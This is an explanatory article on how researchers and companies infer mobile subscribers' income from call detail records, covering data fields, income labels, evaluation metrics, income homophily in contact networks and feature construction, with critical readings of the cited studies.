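# Inferring phone users' income from call records, and what it means for privacy

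## Call records, income and how a model links them

Every mobile phone company logs the calls and texts that cross its network so that it can bill its customers. The log shows who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which tower. Since the early 2010s, researchers, companies and at least one government have also used these logs to estimate how rich or poor each subscriber is. They start with people whose income or wealth they already know, use a computer program to find the patterns of phone use that go with having more money, and apply those patterns to everyone else on the network. For *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (2015), Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On surveyed 856 subscribers in Rwanda and then estimated the wealth of 1.5 million others.

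A model can estimate a person's income from how they use their phone, since wealthier people use their phones differently from poorer ones. It can also use who they talk to, because people tend to have contacts with incomes like their own, which sociologists call homophily. The estimate can be used to direct emergency cash to a poor household or a credit card offer to a rich one, even though the subscriber never told the phone company what they earn.

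### What a call record holds

The technical name for one entry in the log is a call detail record, or call record for short. An invented one might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | 8c41f0… | The customer's phone number, scrambled into a code |
| Other party | e97b22… | The number at the other end, scrambled the same way |
| Type | Voice call | Texts produce records too |
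| Direction | Outgoing | The subscriber placed the call |
| Start | 14 March 2026, 19:42:07 | Date and time |
| Duration | 312 seconds | Absent for a text |
| Tower | 40718 | The mast that carried the call |

*Inferring Personal Economic Status from Social Network Location* (Luo, Morone and colleagues, 2017) used records of this form, covering 110 million phone users in an unnamed Latin American country over 122 days. Each record identifies the tower by a code, and operators supply a separate table that gives the tower's location, as Flowminder's *Introduction to mobile phone data* explains. The record therefore places the phone only within the area around the tower, which is small in a city and much larger in the countryside. Many operators also log mobile data sessions, so checking email or opening a social media site can leave a record just as a call does, according to the UN Committee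 of Experts on Big Data's *Planning a Mobile Phone Data Initiative*, a chapter of a manual from May 2026. Another chapter, *Data Quality and Characteristics*, warns that people share phones, swap SIM cards and own several at once, so a user's code does not always stand for one person.

Call records contain a communication's metadata (who, when and where) but not its content, the words spoken or written. Operators do not record content, apart from cases of phone tapping (Blondel, Decuyper and Krings, 2015, *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis*). Income inference uses only metadata, so keeping conversations secret does not protect against it.

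Together, a subscriber's call records show the operator which towers they pass. The tower that carries their late-night calls is probably near home, and the one they use in working hours is probably near their job. Phones also exchange signals with the network while idle. The review *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 15 to 30 minutes as a typical gap between these updates, so they record a phone's location much more often than calls do.

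Payment records can also indicate income. *Evaluating socio-economic state of a country analyzing airtime credit and mobile phone datasets* (Gutierrez, Krings and Blondel, 2013) used the history of prepaid customers' airtime purchases, along with calls, to estimate relative income in an African country. Where people send payments by phone, the operator may also hold those mobile money transactions. The handset model is also a clue, but it can be a weak one. *Evaluating the Socioeconomic Status of a Large Social Event Attendees* (2022) compared the phones active around a fireworks show in Budapest. Phones in Pest were slightly more expensive on average, contrary to the expectation that Buda, where housing costs more, would have newer and more expensive ones.

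### Four things that studies call income

Strictly speaking, income is the money a person receives over some period. In *A Bayesian Approach to Income Inference in a Communication Network*, Fixman, Berenstein and colleagues (2018) used income figures from a bank, averaged them over six months for each client, and set the threshold between low and high income at $340 a month.

Consumption, the value of what a household uses up, takes a lot of work to measure. For the survey behind Aiken, Bellue and colleagues' *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), interviewers in Togo spent about three hours with each of some 6,000 households and asked about spending on more than 200 food and non-food items.

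Wealth is what people own. Poor households in particular often cannot say how much it is worth, so surveys ask about possessions and housing, such as whether the household has a fridge, a motorcycle or electricity. An asset index combines the answers into one score. Blumenstock and colleagues built theirs from the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. The score measures people's wealth relative to one another, not in a currency.

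Luo and colleagues used a fourth measure, a customer's total credit limit across all cards at one bank, which ranged from $50 to $350,000. They preferred it to credit scores, which only range from 300 to 850 and so separate people poorly, and to card spending, which customers may spread over several banks. But they concede that the limit might reflect how much the bank knows about a customer rather than what the customer earns; a new customer with a good salary, for example, could look poor.

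A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A retired couple may own their house and live on very little, while a young engineer may earn well and own almost nothing. Phone data also predict some of the measures better than others. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) predicted several measures separately in four countries and was much more accurate for the asset index than for income. A reported success at predicting "economic status" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the four measures was used.

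### Where the known incomes come from

A model can only learn from people whose answer is already known. Call them labelled users. Researchers have two main ways of getting them.

One way to link income to call records is to ask subscribers about their finances. Blumenstock and colleagues phoned a random sample of subscribers, asked each about 75 questions and obtained their consent to merge the answers with their phone records. The survey took four weeks and cost $12,000, against more than $1 million for a typical national household survey. The consent came from the 856 respondents, but the researchers then applied the model to everybody else. Surveys also miss people. In a 2020 phone survey in Togo, only 35% of the numbers drawn led to a completed interview, and the researchers had to reweight the answers to compensate.

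The other way is to join a bank's customer file to the operator's records. Both companies run their customers' phone numbers through the same hash function, a formula that always turns the same number into the same string of characters. When a string appears in both files, the two rows belong to the same customer, so the analyst can link income to calls without seeing the phone number. Fixman, Berenstein and colleagues did this with a bank that had more than 10 million clients. They obtained a network of about 2 million people with known incomes, who had exchanged about 30 million calls and 5 million texts in three months.

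The scrambling pseudonymises the data by replacing each phone number with a code while keeping each person's records linked together. The join requires these links, but they may also allow someone to work out later who is behind a code. The paper does not describe any step at which the bank's clients agreed to the matching. Luo and colleagues, who matched about 500,000 bank clients in the same way, report a review of more than a year, approval from a university ethics board, and an arrangement under which neither company saw the other's individual records.

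Bank files yield far more income labels than surveys do, but only for people who have a bank account. Fixman, Berenstein and colleagues present their method as a way to estimate the income of people with no banking history, which means applying a model trained on bank customers to people outside that group. The matched data cannot show how well the patterns hold for them.

### Training and testing

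Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. The analyst first reduces each user's records to a list of numbers, called features, such as calls per week or number of contacts. During training, the program adjusts its internal weights so that the outputs it computes from the features match the known labels as closely as possible. The task is classification if the label is a group, such as high or low income, and regression if it is a quantity, such as an asset index.

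A flexible model can fit quirks of the people it was trained on and then predict poorly for anyone new. This is called overfitting. Analysts check for it by testing the model on held-out users, whose labels were not used in training. When few users are labelled, they often use cross-validation. They split the sample into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues went further in their four-country study. They tuned three types of model by cross-validation, picked the best using a second set of people, and reported its results on a third set that they had not used for tuning or selection.

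In a phone network, one user's label can affect another user's features. If Ana's features include the number of her high-income contacts, and Ben is one of them, Ben's label has already been used to compute her features. Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute (2018), in *Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods and Predictors for Income Inference*, therefore divided their labelled users in two. They used the labels of about 75% to compute features and the other 25% to train the models, with five-fold cross-validation.

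### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a model gives 20 held-out users a score for how likely they are to have a high income. Ten of them do. The analyst ranks the users by score and labels the top 12 "high":

| Rank | True income | Model's label | Rank | True income | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | 11 | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | 12 | Low | High |
| 3 | High | High | 13 | Low | Low |
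| 4 | Low | High | 14 | High | Low |
| 5 | High | High | 15 | Low | Low |
| 6 | High | High | 16 | Low | Low |
| 7 | Low | High | 17 | High | Low |
| 8 | High | High | 18 | Low | Low |
| 9 | High | High | 19 | Low | Low |
| 10 | Low | High | 20 | Low | Low |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. Here, 8 of the "high" labels and 6 of the "low" ones are correct, so accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Accuracy is easy to understand, but a useless model can still score high on it. If 95% of people in a population have low incomes, a model that labels everyone "low" is 95% accurate, even though it identifies no one with a high income.

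Precision is the share of "high" labels that are right, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of truly high-income users whom the model finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the analyst labels only the top five users "high", precision rises to 80% and recall drops to 40%.

Which error matters more depends on who is using the model and whom they want to find. Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute say that in their practical work they would rather find more high-income users than have higher precision. An aid programme is looking for poor people, and missing someone does more harm. The Togo model had a recall of 47%, so it missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach.

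The F-score combines precision P and recall R as (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R), where b sets the weight of recall relative to precision. For the 20 users, the score is 0.73 with b = 1 (F1) and 0.79 with b = 4, which Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute added because they preferred recall.

All of these figures change with the cut-off, but AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that the model scores a random high-income user above a random low-income one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten high-income and ten low-income users make 100 pairs, and the high-income user scores higher in 79 of them, so the AUC is 0.79. The curve plots recall against the share of low-income users wrongly labelled "high" (4 of 10 in the table) as the cut-off moves from strict to lax.

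Computing AUC from the final labels instead of the scores discards the ranking within each label. For two groups of equal size, the result is then the same as the accuracy, which is 0.70 in this example. The AUCs that Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute give for their standard machine-learning models match the accuracies to within 0.001, which suggests that they were computed from labels. An AUC computed this way looks worse than it should beside one computed from scores.

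For regression, the usual measure is Pearson's correlation, the covariance of the predicted and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's version uses ranks instead of amounts, so a few very large incomes cannot dominate it. Blumenstock and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.68 between predicted and surveyed wealth, which means the predictions account for about 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation between people. When they averaged the predictions over Rwanda's 30 districts and compared them with a government survey, the correlation rose to 0.92. Individual errors largely cancel in an average, so the district figure doesn't show how accurately the model predicts any one resident's wealth.

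### Who could make the inference

Attribute inference uses data about a person or their contacts to estimate a trait that the person has not disclosed. Unlike a salary found in a stolen payroll file, the estimate may not exist until a model produces it, and it may be wrong.

Phone operators are best placed to infer their users' income. They already have the call records, lack only the income labels, and can get the software free. Imperial College London's *bandicoot*, an open-source toolbox for analysing phone metadata, lists the operators Orange and Telenor among its users. The Inter-American Development Bank features Cider, a toolkit that a Berkeley laboratory developed to predict poverty from phone data.

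An operator can also sell or pass the records to another firm. Staff of Grandata, a data company, co-wrote both papers led by Fixman and the study by Luo and colleagues, which tested its method by texting a credit card offer to more than 650,000 people. Governments are interested in phone data too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government used phone-based estimates to decide who in the country's 100 poorest cantons would receive cash.

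Blondel and colleagues note that operators never give names and phone numbers to outsiders and that they bind their research partners by contract. Those contracts don't bind someone who steals the records. To infer incomes, however, the thief would still need some users whose incomes are known, which would require a second stolen file, such as a bank's. Otherwise the thief would have to use a cruder measure, such as housing prices around the tower that carries a subscriber's calls at night.

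## Why income shows in who calls whom

Researchers represent a phone network as a communication graph, in which each user is a point and a link joins any two users who called or texted each other. The graph doesn't include incomes, but people tend to communicate with others who earn similar amounts, a pattern called homophily, so knowing what someone's contacts earn helps to estimate what that person earns. Rich users may also occupy better-connected parts of the graph than poor ones. If so, the pattern of links would help to estimate income even when no contact's income is known, though the evidence for this is weaker.

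### Contacts from the same class

Leo, Fleury and colleagues (2016), in *Socioeconomic correlations and stratification in social-communication networks*, measured income homophily in Mexico. They had 21 months of calls and texts from one operator and eight months of records from one bank. The people who appeared in both datasets formed a connected network of 992,538. The bank had income data for only some clients, so the researchers ranked everyone by average monthly debit card spending. Among clients whose income was known, spending and income correlated at 0.76.

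The researchers cut the ranking into nine classes with equal total spending, so the poorest class has the most people and the richest has the fewest. Then they counted the links between every pair of classes and compared each count with the number expected by chance. To simulate chance, they picked two links at random and swapped their ends, so that Ana–Ben and Carla–Dan might become Ana–Dan and Carla–Ben. They did this almost ten million times, then repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results. Swapping changes who each person's contacts are, but not the person's class or number of contacts.

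The comparison gives a ratio for each pair of classes:

L(i, j) = observed links between classes i and j / links between them in the randomised network

A ratio of 1 means that two classes have as many links as chance would produce. The ratios were highest within a class or between neighbouring classes and lowest between classes far apart. The richest class had about 2.25 times as many links to itself as chance would produce. People in the middle classes had more links to the classes above them than to those below.

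A single contact is weak evidence of a user's income, even though links within the richest class are 2.25 times as common as chance would predict. Suppose that class accounts for 2% of all link ends. By chance, 2% of a rich person's contacts would be rich too, and 2.25 times that is 4.5%. Likewise, knowing that a user has one contact in the richest class would raise the chance that the user belongs to it from 2% to 4.5%. A useful estimate has to combine several contacts.

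The effect is stronger at the very top. Leo and colleagues removed people from the network in order of spending, poorest first, and measured how densely those who remained were linked. The richest group, which remained last, was about eight times as densely linked as the same group in the randomised network. Rich people having more contacts could not explain this, because the randomisation preserves everyone's number of contacts. That number hardly rose with spending anyway (the correlation was 0.036).

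The network leaves out most of its members' contacts. They have about four each, compared with 24 in the operator's full graph, because the rest are not in the bank's file. Leo and colleagues also warn that the poorest Mexicans are probably under-represented, since many have no bank account or no phone. The study's ratios therefore describe only how bank clients mix with other bank clients.

### Position in the network

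Luo and colleagues looked at where people sit in the graph, leaving aside what their contacts earn. After removing call centres and other lines that did not behave like a person's phone, they had 107 million users and 246 million links. They knew the credit limits of about 502,000 of these users. Their preferred measure of position was collective influence, which two of them had devised earlier to find the people whose removal would break a network into pieces fastest. For a person i it is

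CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σⱼ (kⱼ − 1)

where k is a person's number of contacts and the sum runs over everyone exactly ℓ steps away from i. Luo and colleagues found that two steps were enough. Here is the calculation for two people in a small network:

```
A              F   G                L
 \              \ /                 |
  Rosa --- B --- D --- H --- K --- Luis
 /                                  |
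C --- E --- I                       M
      |
      J
```

Rosa has three contacts: A, B and C. The people two steps away from her are D, who has four contacts, and E, who has three. Her collective influence is (3 − 1) × [(4 − 1) + (3 − 1)] = 10. Luis also has three contacts, but the only person two steps away from him is H, who has two. His collective influence is (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2, although a simple count of contacts would rank him equal to Rosa.

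The researchers grouped the bank clients by age and collective influence, and calculated what share of each group was wealthy. They counted clients as wealthy if their credit limit was above $4,000, which put them in the top quarter. The wealthy share rose with collective influence among both men and women, in richer and poorer postcodes, and at every age above 24.

Other measures of position did about as well. R², the share of the variation that a fitted model accounts for, was 0.93 for collective influence combined with age and 0.92 for the number of contacts. It was 0.96 for both PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages, and the k-shell index, which shows how close a person is to the network's densely linked core. Luo and colleagues preferred collective influence mainly because it separates people more finely than the k-shell index, which divides 107 million people into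 only 23 levels. They call collective influence a useful strategy and "by no means the only or best" one.

The pattern also does not hold everywhere. An early study reviewed by Tan and colleagues found that UK areas whose residents have more diverse contacts tend to be better off. *The bridging and bonding structures of place-centric networks* reports the opposite for a developing country, where positions that bridge separate parts of the network were associated with poverty. The nodes in that analysis were phone towers, so it does not directly contradict a result about people. Still, an analyst who applied the link between position and wealth from one country to another without new labels could get it backwards.

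### The credit card test

Luo and colleagues tested whether network position was of practical use by running a marketing campaign with a newer graph of 72 million people. They texted a bank's credit card offer to 656,944 people, in ten groups of roughly equal size ranked by collective influence, and to a control group of 48,000 people chosen at random. In the control group, 0.331% asked for the card. Among the ranked groups, the rate rose from 0.26% in the lowest to 1.0% in the ninth, then fell to 0.87% in the highest. The researchers report a threefold gain for the top influencers, which fits the ninth group, but the tenth group's rate was about 2.6 times the control group's.

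The control group is an unreliable baseline, though. The ten groups together had a response rate of 0.63%, nearly double the control group's. If they had been a fair cross-section of the same network, their average should have been close to the control group's, so the two sets of recipients probably differed in something besides network position. Comparing the ten groups with one another avoids this problem. The ninth group responded 3.9 times as often as the lowest. Luo and colleagues report a fivefold increase, but their counts don't support it.

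The campaign measured interest in a credit card, which is only loosely related to wealth, and did not check whether the people who responded were rich. The researchers concede that the validation is indirect and that other factors, such as where people live, could have contributed to the response. The extra responses may still be useful to a marketer, whatever caused them.

### Averages of groups and guesses about individuals

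Luo and colleagues gave each client a score based equally on their rank by age and their rank by collective influence. They grouped clients by score, calculated the share of wealthy clients in each group and fitted a line through the shares. The line has an R² of 0.99, which means it accounts for 99% of the variation between groups. This figure excludes the variation among clients within each group.

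An invented example shows how much that can hide. Take 1,000 people, 250 of them wealthy, and sort them by some score into ten groups of 100:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy people | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 31 | 35 | 39 | 43 |

Each group has exactly four more wealthy people than the one before, so the ten points lie on a straight line and R² is 1. But even in group 10 most people are not wealthy, so the most accurate guess for each person is "not wealthy". That guess is right 75% of the time, the same accuracy an analyst would achieve without the score.

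For individuals, R² is the variance of the ten group shares (0.0132) divided by the variance of the yes-or-no outcome across all 1,000 people (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875), which is 0.07. The same score for the same people has an R² of 1 for groups.

The score still has some value. Its AUC is 0.68, and a bank that contacted only group 10 would reach 43 wealthy people per hundred instead of 25, although most of the people it contacted would still not be wealthy.

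The real score did better than the invented one at the top end, where about 70% of clients were wealthy. But age makes up half of the score and on its own has a correlation of 0.42 with credit-limit rank, so an analyst could get part of the result from a date of birth.

Luo and colleagues explain in their supplement that they grouped people because regression on individuals did not work. Credit limits cluster at round numbers, their spread changes with the score, and unknown factors add a lot of noise to any one person's limit. The paper's claim that network position "can accurately predict socioeconomic indicators at the personal level" therefore goes further than its evidence.

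### Oslo

*Quantifying social segregation in large-scale networks* (Reme, Kotsadam and colleagues, 2022) avoided the gaps in bank files by using Norway's official register of earnings. It combined the register with three months of calls and texts in Oslo from 2013. The phone operator served about half the city's population.

Privacy rules barred the researchers from matching call records to income data person by person, so they matched them by place. They assigned each subscriber a home tower, the one that carried most of their traffic between 7 pm and 7 am, and estimated the mean income of the people living around each of the 689 towers. Then they tested whether towers with similar incomes exchanged more calls and texts, after controlling for the towers' income levels, how busy the towers were and the distance between them.

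A 10% larger income difference between two towers went with 2.98 fewer calls and texts between them. For scale, fewer than 43% of tower pairs exchanged three or more. Rich areas were also more closely connected. When A communicated with both B and C, B and C usually communicated too, and this was more common among the 100 richest towers (a weighted share of 0.90) than among the 100 poorest (0.82). The researchers found a similar pattern in a large South Asian city, using incomes from a household survey. The overall effect of income differences was somewhat weaker there, but the richest 5% kept even more to themselves.

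The Oslo study is good evidence that income homophily exists in a rich country with a strong welfare state. Like an R² of 0.99, though, it is poor evidence of how strong homophily is between individuals, because a tower's average doesn't show which of its residents made the calls. The date also matters, because in 2013 more than half of Norwegians had never used an internet calling or messaging service. Reme and colleagues note that such services have since become many people's main way of talking to friends, so ordinary call records probably capture less of a person's social life than they did then.

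### Neighbourhood, workplace, age and the cost of calling

*Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), a review of research on networks and inequality, divides homophily into exposure (whom people come across) and choice (whom they pick from those they come across). The distinction hardly affects prediction, as long as the same causes operate among the people the model was trained on and those it is applied to. But it does affect how much contacts reveal about income beyond what other data already show. If people had contacts with similar incomes only because they lived near each other, an analyst who knew their home tower would learn little more about their income from their calls.

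Where people live clearly explains some of the pattern. In Mexico, Leo and colleagues found that contacts from the same class lived closer together than contacts from different classes. But counting links cannot show how much this contributes. *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly* (Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with imaginary societies. In one, the classes live apart and people befriend whoever lives nearest, regardless of class. In another, people make friends farther away and prefer their own class. These two societies can have the same numbers of links within and between classes.

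To separate the two causes, Happenhofer and colleagues fitted a model to counts of Facebook friendships between US postcode areas. They estimated that social segregation by income is two to three times as strong as traditional geographical segregation. "Social" segregation here means any separation between income groups that home location does not explain, so it includes sorting by school and employer as well as personal preference.

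The answer also depends on how finely one draws the neighbourhood. Kazmina, Heemskerk and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-economic Segregation in a Population-Scale Social Network*, used Dutch registers covering 17.2 million people to link households through family, school, work and next-door neighbours. They then correlated the income brackets of linked households:

| Households linked by | Correlation of income brackets |
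|---|---|
| Same administrative neighbourhood | 0.10 |
| Family | 0.14 |
| School | 0.16 |
| Work | 0.20 |
| Living next door | 0.34 |
| All four kinds of tie together | 0.22 |

Next-door neighbours are much more alike than residents of the same official neighbourhood, which typically has a few thousand households. A study that controls for the distance between phone towers, as the Oslo one did, can therefore miss much of the sorting by street or building. However, the registers only show who could easily meet, so they can't confirm that neighbours actually talk.

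The workplace also brings together people with similar pay. Work ties were the most numerous in the Dutch data and had the second-highest correlation. In Oslo, people from rich areas mostly spent the working day around others from rich areas. Those who spent it among people from a different income group had slightly less segregated calls, but the segregation did not disappear.

*Social capital II* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) uses the friendships of 70.3 million US Facebook users. People of low socioeconomic status have a smaller share of high-status friends than people of high status do. About half of that difference comes from exposure, meaning who is present in their schools, workplaces, neighbourhoods and other groups, and the other half from whom they befriend there.

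Contacts may also become more alike after they meet, for instance when one helps another find a job. Leo, Karsai and colleagues (2018), in *Correlations and dynamics of consumption patterns in social-economic networks*, found in the Mexican data that people who call each other have similar spending patterns, especially on education, hotels and flights. They could not tell whether these people had connected because they were already similar or had become similar by influencing each other.

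Age is a harder alternative explanation to rule out, because older people tend to be better off and people talk mostly to others of about their own age. *Planetary-Scale Views on an Instant-Messaging Network* (2008) found this preference for similar ages among users of a messaging service. In Mexico, the richer classes were older and also more male, with women making up 45% of the poorest class and 25% of the richest.

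If age were the only reason contacts had similar credit limits, the correlation between two contacts' limits would be roughly 0.42 × 0.42 times the correlation between their ages. This would be at most 0.18, even if everyone talked only to people their own age. Fixman, Berenstein and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.474 between callers' incomes. The comparison mixes two datasets and two measures of economic status, but it suggests that age alone does not explain why contacts are economically similar.

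Finally, poor people might call less to save money. Luo and colleagues estimated that a typical phone bill was $17 a month, on an income of about $600, and found no significant relation between wealth and the number of calls and texts per contact. But they could not rule out that cost affects how people use their phones. If cost leads poor users to keep in touch with fewer people, their collective influence would be lower. That would not explain why people in the Mexican data tended to contact others in their own class, because each person has as many contacts in the randomised network as in the real one.

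## Turning call records into features: own use, ego networks and contacts' income

A subscriber may generate anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of call records in three months, but a standard model requires the same set of features for every subscriber. The choice of features determines what the model can learn and whose data the analyst needs. Some features describe only the subscriber's own phone use, while others draw on the calls or incomes of other people.

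Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute compared six sets of features built from the same three months of records. For each link between two users in the communication graph, they first totalled the calls, call time and texts in each direction. Three sets, Ring 1 to Ring 3, use only these totals and the number of contacts. The other three, Cat 1 to Cat 3, also use the contacts' income.

### Ring 1 and Cat 1 for one user

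Ring 1 has eight features. It counts four quantities (calls, call time, texts and contacts) once for incoming and once for outgoing traffic. The lecture slides by Sarraute (2019), *Ciencia de Redes (Humanas y Sociales)*, give a formula for each. For a user v, the incoming calls are

incalls(v) = Σ calls(e), summed over all links e that end at v

and the number of incoming contacts is simply the number of those links.

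Cat 1 keeps these eight features, which cover four quantities in two directions, and adds two versions of each, one counting only low-income contacts and the other only high-income contacts. These 16 new features bring the total to 24.

Take an invented user, Elena, who has five contacts:

| Contact | Income | Calls in | Minutes in | Texts in | Calls out | Minutes out | Texts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
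| Hugo | High | 6 | 30 | 2 | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| Inés | High | 3 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| Jorge | Low | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Karla | Not in the bank's file | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Marco | High, but held back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

Adding up the columns gives her features. The first two rows below are Ring 1, and all six together are Cat 1:

| | Calls | Minutes | Texts | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
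| Incoming, everyone | 12 | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| Outgoing, everyone | 14 | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| Incoming, high-income | 9 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Incoming, low-income | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Outgoing, high-income | 9 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| Outgoing, low-income | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Karla and Marco count towards only the first two of the six rows, because the analyst has no income for Karla and ignores Marco's for a reason explained below. This is why the 9 and 2 incoming calls from known earners do not add up to 12.

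The same contacts look different depending on which of the four quantities is used. Two of Elena's three contacts with a usable income are high earners. They account for 96% of her call time with those three people but only 38% of the texts. A model given all the totals can learn from the labelled users which total best predicts income.

A zero in the lower rows can reflect either a user's behaviour or missing data. Elena has a zero because she made no calls to Jorge. But a user whose contacts are all missing from the bank's file gets sixteen zeros because the analyst doesn't know the contacts' incomes. Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute report separate results for users who have at least one contact with a known income.

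### Further rings

Ring 2 adds the same eight totals for the links between a user's contacts and the people one step further out. If Hugo calls Nora, who has no contact with Elena, his calls enter Elena's Ring 2. His calls to Inés enter none of Elena's rings, because Hugo and Inés are both Elena's direct contacts. Ring 3 covers the links one step beyond Ring 2. The categorical versions sort each link by the income of the person at its outer end, so Hugo's calls to Nora count as high-income or low-income depending on Nora's income.

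Each set keeps everything in the smaller ones:

| Rings included | Plain features (Ring) | Categorical features added | Total (Cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 24 | 48 | 72 |

In Sarraute's formulas, the label "incoming" changes meaning between rings. An incoming call in Ring 1 travels towards the user, but in the outer rings it travels away from the user, to the person further out. This doesn't harm a model, because the rule is the same for every user, but it could mislead someone who tries to explain a prediction from the feature names.

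The outer rings also grow quickly. If everyone had 24 contacts, about the average in the Mexican operator's full graph, and no two people shared any, Ring 1 would cover 24 links, Ring 2 would add 552 and Ring 3 another 12,696. Real contacts overlap, so the true numbers are lower, but a Ring 3 total still describes a large part of the network more than it describes the user. In the experiments, adding the third ring to the categorical features changed accuracy by at most about 0.01.

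### Why the labels are split 75/25

Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute trained their models on 25% of the labelled users, including Marco. They took contacts' incomes only from the other 75%, so Marco's income is not used in Elena's features.

Without some such rule, a user's own label can leak into the features used to predict it. Suppose Elena is a labelled user with a high income and five contacts. An analyst counts the high-income people each contact talks to and adds up the counts. Elena's own label adds five to the total, because all five contacts talk to her, but it would add nothing if her income were low. A model trained on this feature would learn to recover the label from the total, then fail on users whose incomes are unknown. *Label-Enhanced Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Node Classification* (2022) describes the same failure in models that receive every training label through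 the graph.

Sarraute's rings avoid this direct leak because they count only links that lead away from the user. A subtler leak would remain if the same labels were used both to build features and to train and test the model. If Elena were in the training set and Marco in the test set, her high-income totals would already include Marco's income label. The split prevents this because the model never has to predict the income of anyone whose label was used to build features.

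The drawback is that a quarter of the known incomes are never used to describe a contact, and three quarters are never used as training examples. In *Why Propagate Alone?*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) analyse a common alternative, which redraws the split at random in each round of training so that every labelled user is sometimes an input and sometimes a target.

For a simplified linear model, they proved that these random splits have the same average effect as using every label except the user's own, together with a penalty on large weights. The prediction is based on

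(P − C)Y

where Y holds the known labels, P sets how much each person's label counts towards each other person's prediction, and C is the diagonal of P, the weight each person's label has in their own prediction. Subtracting C removes the direct leak.

Splitting labels also changes the scale of the features. If an analyst trains with 75% of the labels as inputs and later uses all of them to describe new users, the categorical counts will be about a third higher than in training. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the input label counts by the share of labels in use.

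### Timing, movement, money and handsets

The ring totals leave out when and where a call took place, what the user pays and which phone they own. Other studies use all of these. The main families of features have changed little in ten years. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) still uses call activity, mobility, social networks and handset type, taken from 2013 Sri Lankan records.

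Timing features include the share of activity at night, the gap between calls and how long someone takes to answer a text. Imperial College London's *bandicoot* calculates such features for each week and then averages the weeks. In its example, a user's calls last 28 seconds on average in one week, 134 in the next and 51 in the third, so the feature is 71 seconds. The average over all ten calls is 56 seconds, because the week with the 134-second average had only two calls. *bandicoot* also reports the variation between weeks and can repeat the calculation for weekends, nights, calls or texts alone, so one measure can produce dozens of features.

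Mobility features describe which towers carry a person's calls. A common one is the radius of gyration, the root-mean-square distance of a person's recorded positions from their average position. It is small for someone who stays near home and large for a long-distance driver. *bandicoot* groups positions into half-hour slots so that ten calls from one place in quick succession do not count as ten visits.

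The places themselves may reveal more than the distances. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* included the number and share of each subscriber's calls in each of Togo's 40 prefectures. These location features alone predicted consumption nearly as well as the full set (a correlation of 0.42 against 0.46). Much of the predictive value of mobility data may therefore come from identifying which areas are poor.

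Prepaid customers also leave records of their top-ups. *Deep Learning Applied to Mobile Phone Data for Individual Income Classification* (Sundsøy, Bjelland and colleagues, 2016) matched phone records to the household incomes of about 80,000 people in an Asian country. The amount per top-up predicted income better than the total amount did, and poorer users usually topped up in smaller amounts. A person who buys $1 of credit ten times spends as much as someone who buys $10 once, but may have less cash on hand.

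Handset brand was also among their strongest features. Cheap brands were popular with poorer users, and expensive smartphones were a status symbol. This pattern depends on the local market, as the small difference between Buda and Pest shows.

### Diversity of contacts

Two people with five contacts each can divide their attention very differently. Analysts often measure this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

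where pᵢ is the share of a user's calls and texts exchanged with contact i. Elena exchanged 12 each with Hugo, Inés and Jorge, 4 with Karla and 3 with Marco. Her entropy is 1.48, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five contacts. If 39 of the 43 had been with Hugo and one with each of the others, it would be 0.44.

Luo and colleagues found that the wealthiest 1% of their bank clients had more diverse contacts than the poorest 10%. In the UK study reviewed by Tan and colleagues, the diversity of an area's contacts correlated at 0.73 with its prosperity, more strongly than call volume or the number of contacts. Tan and colleagues also describe a study of Côte d'Ivoire in which regions that started a larger share of calls to other regions had higher incomes, with a correlation of 0.80. Both correlations are across areas, not individuals.

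### Whose data each family needs

| Family | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (Ring 1) | Calls received | The user's own records |
| Timing | Share of calls at night | The user's own records |
| Mobility | Radius of gyration | The user's own records and a table of tower locations |
| Top-ups | Average amount per top-up | The user's own payments |
| Handset | Brand | The user's own device details |
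| Diversity of contacts | Entropy | The user's own records |
| Links among contacts | Share of contacts who call each other | The contacts' records |
| Outer rings and network position | Ring 2, collective influence | Records of contacts and people further out |
| Contacts' income (Cat 1) | Minutes with high-income contacts | The user's own records and the contacts' incomes |

Cat 1 requires the contacts' incomes but not their call records, while Ring 2 requires their call records but nobody's income. Cat 2 and Cat 3 require both.

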